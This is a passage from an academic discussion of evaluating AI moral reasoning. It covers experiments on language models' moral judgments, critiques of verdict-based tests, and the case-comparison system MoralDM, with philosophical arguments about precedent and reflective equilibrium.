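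They therefore examined how six language models reached their conclusions. The models had to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment, and list what other information would be needed. In the first experiment, 590 members of the public compared the models' answers with one another and with the best of several human answers. On all five tasks, every model's answers did at least as well as the human ones.

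The 12 short stories in that experiment came from earlier research and contained little besides the relevant facts. The second experiment used new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. The models in the first experiment included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date, so the results are better evidence about testing than about current models. MoralDM, like the models in the first experiment, was given simplified stories and did not have to pick out the relevant facts.

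Judging the reasoning still depends partly on majority opinion, and a majority can prefer an unsound argument. In the first experiment, members of the public decided which reasoning was better, and on average 72% of them agreed on the winner.

Most evaluations of language models' moral competence still test the models' verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers containing such evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts*. Fifty-two compared the verdicts with a reference answer, 28 checked whether similar questions got consistent answers, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues argue that when reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare with.

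Either answer to the convoy dilemma might pass a test of reasonableness if the reasons for it were good. MoralDM's reasons would then matter more than its verdict. One of its reasons is that the utilities are not distant, but an evaluator could fairly object that 1,000 deaths are far worse than 100.

### What comparison can still justify

Comparing cases can expose an inconsistency even if it can't resolve it. SME is well suited to this because it produces a score and also identifies the statements that don't match. In the kidney example, a program could report that the cases differ only in that one donor agreed and the other refused, and leave a person to judge whether this matters. This use relies only on Guarini's modest principle that people should explain why they treat similar cases differently, so the score doesn't have to measure moral likeness.

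People can also revise verdicts and principles in light of each other. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. Suppose a library contains the majority's verdicts on the patio bomb (throw it) and the convoy (don't redirect it). Someone proposes the principle that it is acceptable to cause deaths as a side effect of preventing many more. This principle fits the verdict on the bomb but not the verdict on the convoy.

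They could change the convoy verdict, or keep it and amend the principle to forbid taking away aid already on its way to people who need it. A further case could help them choose, such as one where the trucks haven't left and nobody has promised the food to either camp. If they would still refuse to send the food to the second camp, the amendment doesn't explain their verdict, and they have more reason to suspect a bias.

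Verdicts that survive this process have better support than those from a single vote, which makes the premise that the stored verdicts are right more plausible. The premise could still be false, because a group with a shared prejudice might adjust all its cases and principles to fit it. MoralDM also has no step for reconsidering a stored verdict, so people would have to revise it themselves.

Guarini doubts that anyone could check a whole library in this way. With 100 cases, there are a million possible statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like a third", and checking their consistency with truth tables would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. However, a computer could check them quickly by searching for loops instead. A contradiction among these statements would form a loop in which each pair of cases is more alike than the next and the last pair is more alike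 than the first.

Guarini's other objection is stronger. If a program reported only that one verdict made the library more coherent than another, people would learn little about what to do. They need to know which similarities matter and why the differences don't, and they can consider only a few cases at a time.

People can also challenge a precedent once they know what it is. Guarini describes two lawyers who cite conflicting precedents, each similar to the case before the court. One lawyer may resolve the conflict by showing that one outcome fits better with a manageable number of other decisions. Similarly, someone who learns that a program relied on the willing donor can object that the new donor refused. Knowing the precedent gives people a chance to notice when structural similarity has failed as a guide to moral likeness, though it doesn't make that guide reliable.

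With these changes, the argument for following a precedent becomes more cautious:

1. Anyone who judges two similar cases differently should cite a difference that matters.
2. The earlier verdict has survived comparison with other cases and with principles.
3. People who know the facts of the new case have looked for a difference that matters and found none.
4. They are therefore justified in following the earlier verdict until someone finds such a difference.

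The similarity score can help people find the earlier case, but it is not one of the premises of this argument. The argument does not justify the verdict of a program that acts on the score before anyone has looked for differences between the cases.
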